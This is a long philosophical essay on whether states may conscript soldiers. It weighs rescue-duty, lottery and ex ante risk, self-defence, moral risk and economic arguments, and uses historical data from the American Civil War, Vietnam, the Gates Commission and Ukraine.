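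In *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism*, Fabre treats fighting a just war as a kind of rescue, because soldiers in such a war fight mostly to defend other people. She argues that the duty to rescue can begin before the emergency does. A man who cannot swim has no duty to jump into a deep pond to save a child, but he was wrong not to learn if he could have done so easily and could have foreseen that a child would probably need him. Fabre uses this to defend keeping an army in peacetime, and the same reasoning might support the short training that most European conscripts now receive. The duty lapses if preparing for it would be too great a burden. She leaves open whether citizens owe each other protection as fellow citizens or simply as people in danger, and she extends the duty to victims of mass atrocities abroad.

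*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* argues that the duty is a special one that arises when a rescuer physically encounters a victim, and not from a general requirement to prevent harm or a social contract for mutual protection. On that view, this extension would fail, because a clerk who lives two hundred miles from the front has encountered nobody, and we can't infer anything about what he owes from the pond case.

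I̶t is hard to believe that distance matters so much.

Someone who could save the child by phoning the keeper of a sluice gate seems to have as strong a duty to call as a passer-by has to sacrifice his shirt. A bigger difference between the pond and the draft is that only one person can save the child, while millions could join the army. No particular one of them has to go, so someone must decide who does.

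The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman thinks that everyone has a duty to perform easy rescues, and that life without a state would be dangerous enough for this duty to apply. He makes this argument in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (Wellman and Simmons 2005), where he and Simmons defend opposite answers to the title question. George Klosko's reply, *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, describes one of Wellman's examples, in which a group of people need a bus to escape from danger, and Alice, Beth and Carolyn each own part of one. Wellman thinks a mechanic may take the parts without their permission, and a state may force the women to hand them over, because the danger matters more than each woman's control of her own affairs.

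As Wellman recognises, this shows only that the state may coerce people, not that they have a duty to obey. He therefore adds that each person owes a fair share of the common rescue because the rescue was already everyone's duty, whereas on the fair play view people owe a share because they have benefited. But Wellman starts from a duty to perform easy rescues. Paying taxes or handing over part of a bus may be easy enough, but serving in an infantry battalion is not. His theory explains why a state might organise a rescue and compel people to take part, but not why it could demand so much of them.

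### Rawls: only in defence of liberty

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that citizens are bound to a just constitution mainly by a natural duty of justice, which they have without agreeing to anything. His earlier paper had relied mainly on fair play. He calls conscription "a drastic interference with the basic liberties of equal citizenship". Because he gives these liberties priority over other social goals, he allows a state to conscript people only if the defence of liberty itself requires it, and not to gain territory, trade or prestige.

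The liberty at stake may belong to people in other societies. Rawls suggests that if a conscript army were less likely to be used for unjustified foreign adventures, that alone might justify having one. He also allows citizens to refuse to fight in a war with unjust aims, and thinks they may have a duty to refuse if they are likely enough to receive flagrantly unjust orders. He thinks large and powerful states fight unjust wars so often that a person could reasonably refuse all military service for the foreseeable future while accepting that a just war is possible.

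Rawls's principle could permit a draft to keep out an invader who would abolish free elections but kill nobody, even those who resisted. Fabre thinks that such a bloodless invasion would not justify war at all, although she points out that real invaders almost always threaten to kill. An earthquake or an epidemic kills people without attacking their institutions. A defender of the danger argument would presumably allow conscription in response, but it is unclear whether Rawls would.

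Rawls says little about how much risk a conscript must accept. He asks instead that members of society share the risks more or less evenly over the course of their lives, and that the selection have no avoidable class bias. Measuring risk over a lifetime offers a reply to the complaint that drafts burden the young. Everyone is young once, so if each generation takes its turn, nobody bears more than anyone else. But wars don't come at regular intervals. An American man born in 1948 faced the Vietnam draft, while one born in 1960 faced no draft. Rawls accepts that such accidents of history can't be removed entirely.

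### Can a state ask for more than a rescuer owes?

If a rescuer need not give up his life, and some draftees will lose theirs, a draft seems to demand more than the duty of rescue requires. One reply is that the sacrifice a rescuer must make grows with the number of people in danger. Perhaps someone who must give up a finger to save one child must give up a foot to save ten. This seems right up to a point, but hardly anyone thinks a healthy man must let surgeons kill him so that his organs can save five patients.

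With enough lives at stake, it may be permissible to sacrifice someone who has no duty to sacrifice himself. McMahan (2012), in *Individual Liability in War*, thinks that if a runaway trolley is about to kill enough people, someone could be justified in pushing a large man into its path, even though the man does not owe them his life. Tadros makes the same distinction about a munitions plant. Bombing it may be justified in a just war even though the bombs will kill civilians nearby. Those civilians still have a right to live, which the bombers override.

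A government might likewise be justified in drafting people who have no duty to serve, though this is a weaker conclusion than most defenders of the draft want. Fabre, in *Internecine War Killings*, argues that the civilians near the plant may try to shoot the bomber down, because they have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack. If the cases are alike, a man whose right the government overrides may dodge the draft without doing wrong, even while the government is justified in looking for him. The government would also owe compensation to him if he served, or to his family if he died.

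Another reply is that some people owe more than a passer-by does. Parents must take greater risks for their children than for strangers. Fabre thinks that people must also accept greater burdens to repair wrongs they helped to cause, for instance if they failed to oppose their government's arms sales to a dictator who then massacres his people. But a 19-year-old draftee may have been too young to vote when the government sold the arms. And if he owes more because the people in danger are his compatriots, the defender is relying on the membership argument again.

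Conscription can also harm people without killing them. Fabre discusses Ned Dobos's claim that military training morally injures soldiers by wearing down their normal horror of killing. She agrees that this is more than people can reasonably expect one another to bear. She concludes that it is a reason against conscripting unwilling recruits into combat units, but not against letting people enlist if the army checks that they can consent and helps them to recover afterwards. The objection applies even to a draftee who comes home physically unhurt. It is much weaker against drafting someone to drive an ambulance, even on dangerous roads.

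### Why a risk of death is different from death

The most promising reply is that a draft imposes a risk of death rather than certain death. People have a duty to take small risks to save strangers. A passer-by should wade in to save a drowning child even if there is a slight chance that he will drown. Suppose he would rather run a one-in-a-thousand chance of death than lose a finger. If he has a duty to give up the finger to save the child, he can hardly refuse a risk that he minds less. The limit on the injuries he must accept therefore gives a rough limit on the risk he must take. This doesn't justify requiring a very large risk, since few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of death to keep a finger.

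A person at risk also keeps things that certain death takes away. He will probably come home, enjoy the peace and resume his old plans. He can do his duty and still try to survive by digging in or keeping his head down, whereas someone whose duty requires his death cannot do both.

The contrast looks less sharp from the government's side. If it drafts half a million people and 8 per cent of them are likely to die, it can be nearly certain of about 40,000 deaths, though it does not know who will die. Some philosophers doubt that this ignorance matters much, since 40,000 deaths are just as bad whether or not the victims are known in advance. Others think the strength of each person's complaint is what counts, and that someone with a 92 per cent chance of survival has a much weaker complaint than someone who is certain to die. A defender of the draft needs the second view, or something close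 to it.

Actual risks have varied greatly. The rounded figures below come from the records of the US Selective Service System, the US National Archives, the US Department of Defense and the British War Office.

| Group | Number serving | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans drafted from August 1964 to February 1973 | 1.86 million | 17,700 | about 1 in 105 |
| All US forces in the Second World War | 16.1 million | 405,000 | about 1 in 40 |
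| British Army soldiers from the British Isles in the First World War | 5.7 million | 700,000 | about 1 in 8 |

Only the Vietnam figure is a rate for draftees alone. About ten million of the Americans who served in the Second World War were draftees, but the overall total does not give their deaths separately. Britain began conscription in 1916, and its dead include volunteers who had been fighting since 1914, so the rate among conscripts may have been lower. The Vietnam rate includes many men whom the army never sent there. By a widely repeated estimate, about 650,000 draftees went to Vietnam, which would put their death rate at about 1 in 37. Infantrymen faced a higher risk still, though they had the same legal duty as draftees with desk jobs in Germany.

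Someone who thinks people have a duty to accept a 1 per cent risk of death for each other could accept the overall Vietnam death rate if the war had been just, but would need a further argument to accept a 12 per cent rate.

### A lottery that benefits everyone until the draw

That further argument might come from ex ante risk, a person's chance of harm before anyone knows who will be selected. Suppose an invader threatens a country of 10 million people. Each person has a 5 per cent chance of being killed if nobody defends the country and a 1 per cent chance if an army does. To raise the army, the government drafts 5 per cent of the population, or 500,000 people, by fair lottery, and 8 per cent of those drafted die in service.

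| Situation | Each person's chance of death |
|---|---|
| No defence | 5% |
| Defence, before the draw | about 1.4% |
| Defence, after the draw, not drafted | 1% |
| Defence, after the draw, drafted | about 9% |

The 1.4 per cent is the 1 per cent risk that everyone still faces plus 0.4 per cent from a 5 per cent chance of running an 8 per cent risk. Adding the two slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts cases in which both risks would be fatal. Expected deaths fall from 500,000 to about 140,000.

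Before the draw, even someone who cares only about his own survival should support the lottery and want the government to enforce it. A draftee who deserts cuts his risk from 9 per cent to 1 per cent, because one desertion barely weakens the army. Without enforcement, many draftees would therefore leave and the defence would collapse. Unlike the pond case, the lottery gives each person a selfish reason to accept a rule under which he may have to take a far greater risk than he would owe a stranger.

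But the people the lottery picks are worse off. They face a 9 per cent risk, almost twice what they would have faced under the invader. The government can tell a conscript that the lottery was a good bet for him. He can reply that a roulette player must pay his losses because he chose to play, whereas the government entered him in its lottery without asking.

The argument also proves too much. Everyone gains before the draw as long as the share drafted, multiplied by the draftees' death rate, is less than the 4 percentage points by which the defence lowers the general risk. If the government drafted 5 per cent of the population, everyone would still gain before the draw even if 79 per cent of the draftees died. The same would be true if it drafted 3 per cent and sent them all to certain death, because the draft would add 3 percentage points to each person's risk and the defence would remove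 4. So we cannot decide how much to demand of those drawn just from the fact that everyone gains before the draw.

The philosopher John Harris described such a case in "The Survival Lottery" (1975), where a state kills healthy people chosen at random and uses each one's organs to save several patients. This could lower everyone's chance of an early death, but most people find it monstrous. A defender of the draft can point out that the donors' deaths are the means by which the patients live, while an army does better if its soldiers survive. This difference is real, but it doesn't come from comparing risks of death, so the defender needs a separate principle that limits what the state may do to the people it selects.

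The example also assumes that the danger falls equally on everyone. If an invader meant to kill only one ethnic group, the other citizens would not gain from the lottery even before the draw. A volunteer from abroad, or a citizen already safe overseas, would gain nothing either. For these people, the argument leaves only the ordinary duty of rescue, with its ordinary limit.

The size of the pool matters too, as it did for fair play. If the 500,000 draftees came from only a million young people, each young person's ex ante risk would be 5 per cent (1 per cent plus half of 8 per cent), the same as with no defence.

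The numbers leave out the enemy soldiers and civilians whom the army will kill, as well as wounds, trauma and the loss of several years of a young person's life. They count the deaths of a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old equally. They also rest on the assumptions that the government knows the odds, that the defence will succeed and that too few people will volunteer. If enough people would volunteer, a draft fails the necessity condition, which allows compulsion only when nothing less harmful would do.

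Simmons (2000), in *The Obligations of Citizens and the Justification of Conscription*, makes the more basic objection that a burden can be shared fairly even if nobody should have imposed it. A company executive may not force people to work in his factory, however fairly he selects them. A defender of the draft can reply that nobody's life depends on the factory. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on the danger, not on the fairness of the lottery. The state must show that it may send someone before a fair lottery can settle who goes.

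### Orders that mean certain death

Locke thought a sergeant could order a soldier to march up to a cannon. If the draft is justifiable because it imposes only a risk, such an order needs a separate justification.

Some of these orders are easy to condemn. Fabre imagines an officer who forces a soldier at gunpoint to go over the top of a trench and capture an unimportant hill. The soldier has no duty to obey, because nobody has a duty to sacrifice his life needlessly. Fabre thinks the soldier is permitted to kill the officer if he has no other way to save himself.

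The question is harder when the order is necessary. Suppose a platoon must hold a bridge for an hour so that ten thousand other soldiers can retreat, and nobody in the platoon is likely to survive. The officer could say that every soldier is safer in an army in which some platoon will hold the bridge, and that these soldiers were as likely as any others to benefit. This is the lottery argument again, and it has the same flaw: it would allow almost any sacrifice. Commanders often ask for volunteers for such missions, which suggests they do not consider them an ordinary part of a soldier's duty. But there is no sharp line between a dangerous order and a fatal one. RAF Bomber Command lost about 55,000 of its 125,000 aircrew in the Second World War, or 44 per cent. They had all volunteered to fly, and it is hard to believe that a state could have justified drafting them on the ground that most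 would survive.

Even when a soldier has a duty to obey a just order, an officer may not be entitled to enforce it by threatening to kill him. Fabre argues that a soldier who refuses to fight lets people die, which is generally less serious than killing them and may not warrant a lethal response, though she is unsure about this. She is more confident in a comparison with employment, where courts do not force an employee to do the work he contracted to do but impose some penalty instead. Shooting the soldier also will not make him fight. It could only frighten his comrades into fighting, which would use him merely as a means.

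McMahan disagrees in part. He points out that a threat differs from an attack because the soldier can avoid any harm by doing what he already has a duty to do. If innocent people will die unless the soldier does his duty, he is liable to some coercion, and in principle even to a threat of death if nothing milder would work. McMahan doubts that officers could often justify such threats in practice, because they usually have other means and threats damage the trust a unit depends on. But he thinks it may be permissible to kill the soldier if his refusal is culpable enough and killing him is the only way to make others save many innocent people.

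McMahan's argument depends partly on the soldier's professional duty to protect people, which he thinks makes failing to save them almost as bad as killing them. This is reasonable for a volunteer, but a draftee has the profession only because the state forced it on him, so the state can't use his professional duty to justify forcing him. McMahan's other reason, that the people in danger are the soldier's fellow citizens, also applies to draftees, but it belongs to the membership argument. The danger alone would seem to justify milder penalties, such as prison, which a man can choose instead of serving, whereas the threat of a firing squad leaves him no way to refuse and live.

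### Lotteries and exemptions in practice

Real drafts have seldom spread the risk as evenly as the invented lottery does. The Union's first draft law of the American Civil War, passed in July 1862, let a drafted man hire a substitute, for as much as $1,500. In March 1863 Congress tried to help poorer men by letting anyone pay the government $300 instead of serving. Michael Sandel recounts the result in *What's Just—Drafting Soldiers or Hiring Them?*, in his book *Justice*. The fee was close to a year's wages for an unskilled labourer, and newspapers ran the headline "Three Hundred Dollars or Your Life". Some towns paid it for their draftees, and insurance societies sold policies to cover it. Riots in New York that July killed more than a hundred people. Congress abolished the fee the following year but kept the right to hire substitutes.

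Of about 207,000 men whom the Union drafted, 87,000 paid a fee to avoid service, 74,000 hired substitutes and only 46,000 served. Andrew Carnegie, J. P. Morgan and the future president Grover Cleveland were among those who hired substitutes. A draw that treated rich and poor alike did little to equalise their risk, because a rich man could buy his way out after his name was drawn.

The United States used a lottery again during the Vietnam War. On 1 December 1969, officials drew birth dates to decide the order in which the army would call men born from 1944 to 1950. They had loaded capsules containing the 366 possible dates month by month and failed to mix them properly. The later months stayed nearer the top, so men born in those months tended to get lower numbers and be called earlier. January dates received an average number of 201 and December dates 122, when a fair draw would give about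 184. The army eventually called men with numbers up to 195, which included 26 of the 31 December dates but only 14 of the 31 January dates. For the next lottery, in July 1970, officials used random tables to set the loading order and drew dates and numbers from separate drums.

Whether the 1969 draft lottery wronged men born in December depends on what makes a lottery fair. Nobody planned the bias, and before the draw nobody could have told these men that their chances were worse, so in that sense they faced the same risk as everyone else. But the way officials loaded the capsules made these men more likely to get an early number. If fairness requires that the chances actually be equal, and not just that nobody knows who has the worse ones, the government wronged them by not mixing the capsules better.

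Exemptions probably mattered more than the mixing. The lottery applied only to men who were otherwise available, and students could still defer their service until Congress stopped granting new student deferments in 1971. Exempting one man does not reduce the number of soldiers an army needs, so someone else takes his place. Suppose the government in the invented country drafts only from a million young people, and half of them obtain deferments. The other half must all serve, so each faces a 9 per cent risk that a lottery can no longer reduce.

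Some exemptions are easier to defend. A man with a weak heart would be little use in a trench, and a power-station engineer may save more lives by staying at work. The danger argument supports both exemptions, because it places the duty on people who are able to help. For the same reason, it can count against a lottery. If only a few people have the necessary skill, they must go, and nobody else can share the risk. In 1950, during the Korean War, Congress passed a special draft for doctors and dentists because the army was short of them. It covered men of forty, well past the age at which lawyers or bricklayers were usually drafted.

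## What do critics say is wrong with a draft, even in a just war?

Critics of conscription think that an army's need for someone, such as its need for doctors in 1950, does not justify drafting him, even if the war is just and the shortage is real. Some hold that a person's life and labour belong to him alone. Others doubt that a right to defend people can include a power to send them to their deaths, or object that a draft forces people to kill. Economists have added that governments often draft soldiers only because it looks cheaper than paying them.

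### Forced labour

The novelist Ayn Rand thought the draft was the worst violation of rights in any partly free country. In *The Wreckage of the Consensus*, an essay excerpted by the Ayn Rand Institute, she argues that a state that can force a man to risk death for a cause he may neither approve of nor understand treats his life as its property. If people accept that, she thinks, they have no principled way to defend any lesser right. She scorned conservatives who defended a man's bank account but not his life.

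Rand also rejected the idea that citizens owe service in return for their rights. She thought this made rights a gift from the state, which could then demand something in exchange. In her view people already have their rights, and a government exists only to protect them, so it cannot demand a man's life in return. This is a good reply to Rousseau's claim that life is a conditional gift. It is less effective against someone who thinks that citizens owe service to one another, because Rand denies that people have any enforceable duty beyond respecting each other's rights. On her view, nobody could rightly force the passer-by at the pond to lose a finger, or even ruin his shirt, to save the child.

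Defenders of the draft usually reply that states also compel people to pay taxes and sit on juries. The comparison with taxes doesn't work against Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that taxing a person's earnings is on a par with forcing him to work, since taking what he earned in five hours is like taking the five hours. Rand also wanted governments to be funded by voluntary payments. The comparison therefore has force only for people who accept taxation, and they need to explain why a draft is different.

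The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Threat of Forced Labor Through Mandatory "National Service"* objects that even compulsory civilian service is forced labour and not just an inefficient policy. A draftee loses control of his whole day, whereas a taxpayer can at least choose how to earn the money. But the danger to the draftee's life seems to matter more than the labour. Most people would say that a man in a trench has a far stronger complaint than a conscientious objector who spends nine months pushing hospital trolleys, yet their complaints would be much the same if forced labour were the decisive objection.

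Rand's claim that the draft undermines every other right is also too hasty, because a right can give way in an emergency and still hold the rest of the time. A health officer may quarantine a traveller who might be carrying a deadly disease, and it doesn't follow that the state owns travellers. But the idea of self-ownership is partly right. Other people may not use someone's body just because they would gain more than he would lose, which helps to explain why Harris's organ lottery seems monstrous. Anyone who accepts this can still support a draft, but needs a much stronger reason for it than for a tax.

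### Why self-defence doesn't explain the draft

People often justify a defensive war by pointing out that a person may fight off an attacker. Cheyney Ryan, an American philosopher and pacifist, argues in *Self-Defense and the Obligations to Kill and to Die* (2004) that this creates what he calls the conscription paradox. If the state's right to make war comes from its citizens' right to defend themselves, how can the state conscript those citizens and order them to die? One way to set out the problem is:

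1. A state may wage a defensive war only because its citizens have a right to defend themselves.
2. A right to defend yourself is not a duty to do so. You may run away or surrender instead.
3. A state cannot get from its citizens a power that none of them had.
4. So a state cannot make an unwilling citizen fight.

Ryan (2011) thinks liberal writers have long acknowledged this problem without solving it. Some of their opponents took it as proof that liberalism was mistaken. The Victorian philosopher F. H. Bradley wrote that no theory of a social contract could explain the state's right to compel self-sacrifice "except by the most palpable fictions". Ryan's *Democratic Duty and the Moral Dilemmas of Soldiers* traces this view to Hegel, whose followers concluded that the state's right to wage war could not be reconciled with individual rights, and it rejects war in order to keep those rights.

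Ryan was responding to David Rodin, who attacks the first premise in *War and Self-Defense* (2003). Rodin argues that a nation's right of defence is neither made up of its citizens' personal rights nor like a personal right. He defends both claims in a reply to three other critics, published online in 2012. Jeff McMahan and David Mapel had tried to derive the right of national defence from personal rights, and Rodin thinks they misunderstood how much harm a defender may do. Fernando Tesón had appealed to the moral value of a legitimate state's just institutions. Rodin objects that this cannot explain why international law allows even an unjust state to resist aggression, or why one just state may not conquer another. The issue matters most in a bloodless invasion, where a right to protect lives doesn't obviously permit a war that will kill many people.

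If Rodin is right, there is no paradox, but the most familiar justification for fighting also fails. A defender of the draft would need to argue that the war protects something besides people's lives, and then explain why a particular person must risk his life for it. Rawls tries to do this by appealing to liberty, and Walzer by appealing to a common life.

It seems better to accept the first premise and question the third. Suppose bandits attack a village. Ann may shoot at them to protect herself or Ben. Carl would rather hide in his cellar. If the defenders will die without water, Ann is probably allowed to force Carl to carry some to them, if he can do so fairly safely. So individuals have some power to make others help, and a state could have the same power. But it is much less clear that Ann may force Carl to stand on the wall, where one defender in ten will be killed, since that raises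 the old question of how much a rescuer owes.

Ryan's argument still shows that fighting a war and drafting people for it need separate justifications. The village can be justified in fighting the bandits with volunteers, but it could still be wrong to force anyone else to fight.

### Making people kill

Carl might also object to what he would have to do on the wall. Some soldiers kill people they had no right to kill. Parry and Easton (2023), in *Filling the Ranks*, call the chance of committing a serious wrong a "moral risk". They think this risk is a burden in itself, in addition to any danger, guilt or trauma.

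Parry and Easton support this with an example adapted from Tadros. You wake up with no clear memory of last night. You know that someone wrongfully assaulted and injured another person, and that you were one of the two. A tonic will restore your memory for thirty seconds, and then you will forget it all for good. Parry and Easton would hope to discover that they had been the victim, at least if the injury was not too severe. Their reason couldn't be to avoid years of guilt, since they would soon forget what they learned. They would hope for the same thing even if the attacker had been entirely excusable, for instance because all the evidence suggested that the victim was about to commit a murder.

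The example makes it plausible that doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer, but it doesn't show how bad. Someone might rather have a broken arm than have broken another person's, and still rather kill wrongly than be killed. So moral risk adds to a draftee's complaint, but the example doesn't show whether it is larger than the physical risk.

How much moral risk a draftee faces depends partly on an old dispute over whether soldiers do wrong by killing for an unjust cause. Many writers hold that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill each other if they follow the rules of fighting. If so, a government cannot make its draftees wrongdoers just by sending them into an unjust war. Ryan points out that this view is newer than people tend to think. Medieval writers compared soldiers on the just side to magistrates punishing criminals, and considered soldiers on the unjust side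 guilty of homicide. In the seventeenth century Hugo Grotius separated the law between nations from ordinary morality, which made it possible to see a soldier in a bad cause as a dutiful patriot.

Parry and Easton agree with McMahan that the justice of a war affects what its soldiers may do. But they think military service is morally risky even if he is wrong, because nearly every operation might kill too many civilians or involve a war crime, and both sides in the dispute condemn such acts.

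Moral risk is therefore an objection to a draft even in a just war. A man drafted to repel an invasion may have only a second to decide whether the person walking towards him is a civilian. A year later the army may send him across the border to seize land. Parry and Easton write about recruiting volunteers, but they include coercion among ways of exposing someone to moral risk, and a draft coerces people. Some of the men whom Russian-backed authorities conscripted in occupied eastern Ukraine had an extreme version of this objection, because they had to fight an army defending their own country.

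#### Volunteers and moral risk

Ending the draft does not remove the problem. Parry and Easton conclude that Britain wrongs its young people by the way it recruits them. It recruits from the age of 16 and concentrates its efforts in poorer areas. In 2021–22, 23 per cent of those who joined the British forces were under 18. Three-quarters of the junior recruits assessed in 2015 had a reading age of 11 or below. Recruits who join as minors are more likely than adults to go into combat roles, where the decisions are hardest. Recruitment brochures mention travel and friends but hardly mention killing. The benefits of a military career don't justify this if the state could provide them at less risk.

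A fair draft would spread the moral risk more evenly across social classes, but it would also impose that risk on people who think the war is wrong and would not have volunteered. In a volunteer army these people can stay out, and if enough of them do, the war can become harder to fight. Which system is better in this respect therefore depends on the war, since forcing people to fight is worse the more doubtful the war's justice is.

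#### Refusing one war

Selective conscientious objection is an attempt to protect these people without ending the draft. American law, for instance, exempts only people who oppose all war. A selective objector might have fought Hitler but refuse to fight in Vietnam. The argument for exempting him is:

1. Taking part in an unjust war is seriously wrong.
2. Governments sometimes fight unjust wars while claiming that they are just.
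3. A state should not force people to do what they sincerely and reasonably believe to be seriously wrong.
4. So it should exempt people who sincerely and reasonably believe that a particular war is unjust.

The third premise is also the main reason to exempt pacifists, so it is hard to see why a state should respect a pacifist's conscience but not a selective objector's. One practical difference is that a tribunal can look for signs that someone has been a pacifist for years, whereas an objection to a war that began last month is hard to tell from a wish to stay alive. Critics of exempting selective objectors also worry that people would refuse to fight in just wars, and that taxpayers would demand similar exemptions. The worry about taxpayers seems weaker, because paying for something you oppose is not the same as killing someone.

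McMahan thinks that selective objection would resolve the soldier's dilemma between obeying a democratic government and refusing to do wrong. Ryan disagrees, because he thinks a democracy's institutions have a real claim on its soldiers, and that sending them to fight a war they know to be unjust puts them in a contradictory position that no exemption can resolve. Even if Ryan is too pessimistic, an exemption helps only people who realise that the war is wrong. A conscript who believes his government's lies will never apply for one, yet Parry and Easton think he too has an interest in not killing wrongly.

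### A tax in kind

The economist Milton Friedman argues mainly that governments misunderstand what conscripts cost. In *Why Not a Volunteer Army?*, a 1960s essay reprinted in a later collection (Friedman 1981), he says the real cost of a soldier is the amount for which he would have agreed to serve. If the army pays him less, he bears the difference himself, which Friedman calls a tax in kind. A football star and an unemployed man might dislike the army equally, but the star gives up far more if the army drafts them both. Friedman says that ignoring this cost is like calling the Great Pyramid a cheap project because slaves built it. He also thought a volunteer army would solve the problem of conscientious objectors by making conscientious objection unnecessary.

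Friedman later sat on the President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force, usually called the Gates Commission, which President Nixon appointed in 1969 to plan the end of the draft. Its members disagreed at first but eventually recommended a volunteer force unanimously. The commission's report (1970) estimated the tax in kind for the force that the United States had just before the Vietnam War, at 1969 rates of pay. Draftees, and men who enlisted only because they expected to be drafted, lost about $1.5 billion a year in civilian earnings. It would have taken another $500 million to make them willing to serve. The total came to about $3,600 a man, or 48 per cent of what he would have earned as a civilian. Including income tax, these men's tax rate was more than three times that of comparable civilians.

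This makes it harder to defend the draft by comparing it to taxation. Few people would support a 48 per cent tax only on young men picked by a draft board. The commission observed that conscription lets the majority in a democracy shift the cost of defence onto a minority. Benjamin Franklin had made much the same complaint about Britain seizing merchant sailors for its navy. A seized sailor lost fifty shillings a month, so 100,000 of them would lose three million pounds a year, and they also risked their lives to protect other people's trade.

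The commission also calculated how many volunteers the country would need:

| For a force of 2.5 million | With a draft | Without a draft |
|---|---|---|
| New enlisted men needed each year | 440,000 | 325,000 |
| Men who would enlist anyway | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Others whom the army must draft or attract | 190,000 | 75,000 |

A volunteer force needs fewer recruits because its members stay longer, and training takes up less of everyone's time. The commission thought the army could find 75,000 more men among the 1.5 million who turned 19 and were fit to serve each year. Recruits' basic pay would rise from $180 a month to $315. The net cost to the budget would be about $2.1 billion a year, but draftees had already been bearing most of that cost.

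The United States has relied on volunteers since 1973, including through long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Rostker (2006), in *The Evolution of the All-Volunteer Force*, judges that fears of a shortage of volunteers proved unfounded. This is strong evidence that a rich country can maintain a large standing army without a draft, but weaker evidence that it could fight a war for survival without one, because the United States has not fought such a war in that time.

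Some opponents of the draft disliked Friedman's economic approach. An article from the libertarian Mises Institute objects that drafting people to kill and be killed is a grave crime, and that talk of costs and efficiency misses this. The objection has some force. If the army had paid each draftee enough to make him willing to serve, the tax would have been zero, but he could still complain that nobody had asked him. But the economic argument can persuade people whom the moral one does not. Someone who thinks the state may conscript in an emergency can learn from Friedman that often there is no emergency and the government is just unwilling to pay enough to attract volunteers.

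### Is a volunteer army any fairer?

In *Justice*, the philosopher Michael Sandel recalls asking his students about drafted men who hired substitutes during the Civil War. Almost all of the students think the system was unfair, yet almost all favour a volunteer army. Sandel asks how the two differ. Andrew Carnegie found and paid his own substitute, while American taxpayers today pay soldiers collectively, but in both cases people who would rather not fight pay others to do it for them.

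The Gates Commission considered a similar objection, that higher pay would draw in the poor and especially black Americans. It replied that someone who freely enlists regards the job as an opportunity, and that if black men have worse prospects in civilian life, the remedy is to end discrimination there. It also predicted that black soldiers would make up 18 per cent of a volunteer army, compared with 17 per cent if the draft continued. By 1980 they made up nearly a third of the army's enlisted ranks.

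The commission's reply would be convincing if the country ended the discrimination. Otherwise the state benefits from a disadvantage that it ought to remove. Even so, drafting richer people in place of poor volunteers would not help the poor much. Their complaint is that their other options are bad, and a draft would take away the option they liked best without giving them anything in return.

Sandel also has an objection to the volunteer army that doesn't depend on poverty. We don't let people hire substitutes for jury duty, even willing ones, because we think serving is each citizen's own responsibility. William Galston applied this idea to the army in "A Sketch of Some Arguments for Conscription" (2003), arguing that the volunteer force encourages Americans to think of citizenship as a set of rights without burdens and to watch their wars as spectators. An essay in Cato Unbound appeals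 to ancient Athens, where free men were soldiers, and holds that people who rely on others for their defence are not truly free. A draft may also have the practical benefit of prompting more protest. The National Interest's *Buying Our Way Out of Conscription* recounts how students listened politely to panel discussions about the wars of the day, and suggests that under a draft many of them would have been outside protesting with bullhorns.

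The evidence on this last point is mixed. The draft fueled protests against the Vietnam War, but it also supplied soldiers for it. The Gates Commission thought a volunteer force would be the better check, because the president could enlarge a drafted army by raising the monthly call, while bringing back the draft would require a vote in Congress. Friedman called voluntary recruitment a "continuing referendum" on how the government uses its forces.

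James Pattison compared conscription, all-volunteer forces and private contractors in "The Legitimacy of the Military, Private Military and Security Companies, and Just War Theory" (2011). He judged them mainly by how well they can be expected to fight just wars, but also gave weight to other values, such as democratic control and the treatment of soldiers. He concluded that an all-volunteer force is the most legitimate way to organise an army, despite notable problems.

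I think a simple case supports Pattison's verdict over Galston's. Suppose a garrison needs a thousand soldiers and a thousand suitable people want to go. If the government turns away five hundred of them and drafts five hundred unwilling people instead, it protects nobody better and gives the draftees a serious complaint. The draft might make the country more civic-minded, but that seems a poor reason to make someone risk death, and a government could pursue it with compulsory service that isn't dangerous.

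### When volunteers run short

The case against a draft is weaker when too few people want to serve. Even Friedman thought there was a strong case for compulsion in a major war. If the army needs most of the country's young men, a draft takes little choice away from them, and the pay needed to attract them as volunteers would require very high taxes. A post on the economics website Econlib explains that taxes discourage useful activity, and that the resulting loss grows with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the loss. At some point this loss exceeds the loss from putting the wrong men in uniform. The Gates Commission likewise thought the burdens of conscription would be worth bearing if they were "a necessary price" for peace and security, and it recommended a standby draft that Congress could activate.

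Rand refused to concede this. Even if too few people volunteer, she wrote, the rest of the population has no right to the lives of the country's young men. She also thought that a free country under attack had never lacked volunteers, and that a shortage means either that a corrupt government has demoralised its people or that the war isn't one of self-defence.

The other critics' concessions suggest a fuller version of the necessity condition. A state may draft people only if:

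1. it needs more soldiers for a justified purpose than it has,
2. it has made a serious effort to attract volunteers, with decent pay, training and conditions,
3. no other measure short of compulsion would close the gap, and
4. it drafts no more people, for no longer and on no harsher terms, than closing the gap requires.

The second clause is hard to apply because an army can nearly always find more volunteers by offering more money. If "necessary" means that no amount of pay would attract enough volunteers, a draft is almost never necessary. If it means that volunteers would be inconveniently expensive, the condition is too weak, since taxing people heavily is much less harmful than sending them to their deaths. Under the most reasonable standard, which lies between these, a state should be willing to raise taxes a good deal before it drafts anyone, but it need not ruin the economy that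 supplies its army.

A state that meets all four clauses still has not shown that its draft is permissible, just as a shortage of donors does not allow a hospital to take a kidney by force. To justify the draft, the state also needs either the danger argument or the membership argument.

Ukraine is a good test of whether a draft is necessary when people are already volunteering. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government ordered a general mobilisation and barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. Volunteers were queuing outside the recruiting offices, but the government couldn't know how long that would last. Millions of people left the country within weeks, and if men had been free to join them, those who stayed might have lost hope. It is reasonable to judge necessity by what a government could know when it had to act.

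The queues of volunteers did not last. In December 2023 President Zelensky said his commanders had asked for 450,000 to 500,000 more people. In April 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum draft age from 27 to 25. In February 2025 it offered men aged 18 to 24, most of whom it could not draft, a bonus of a million hryvnias (about $24,000) for a year's service. About 500 had signed up after two months.

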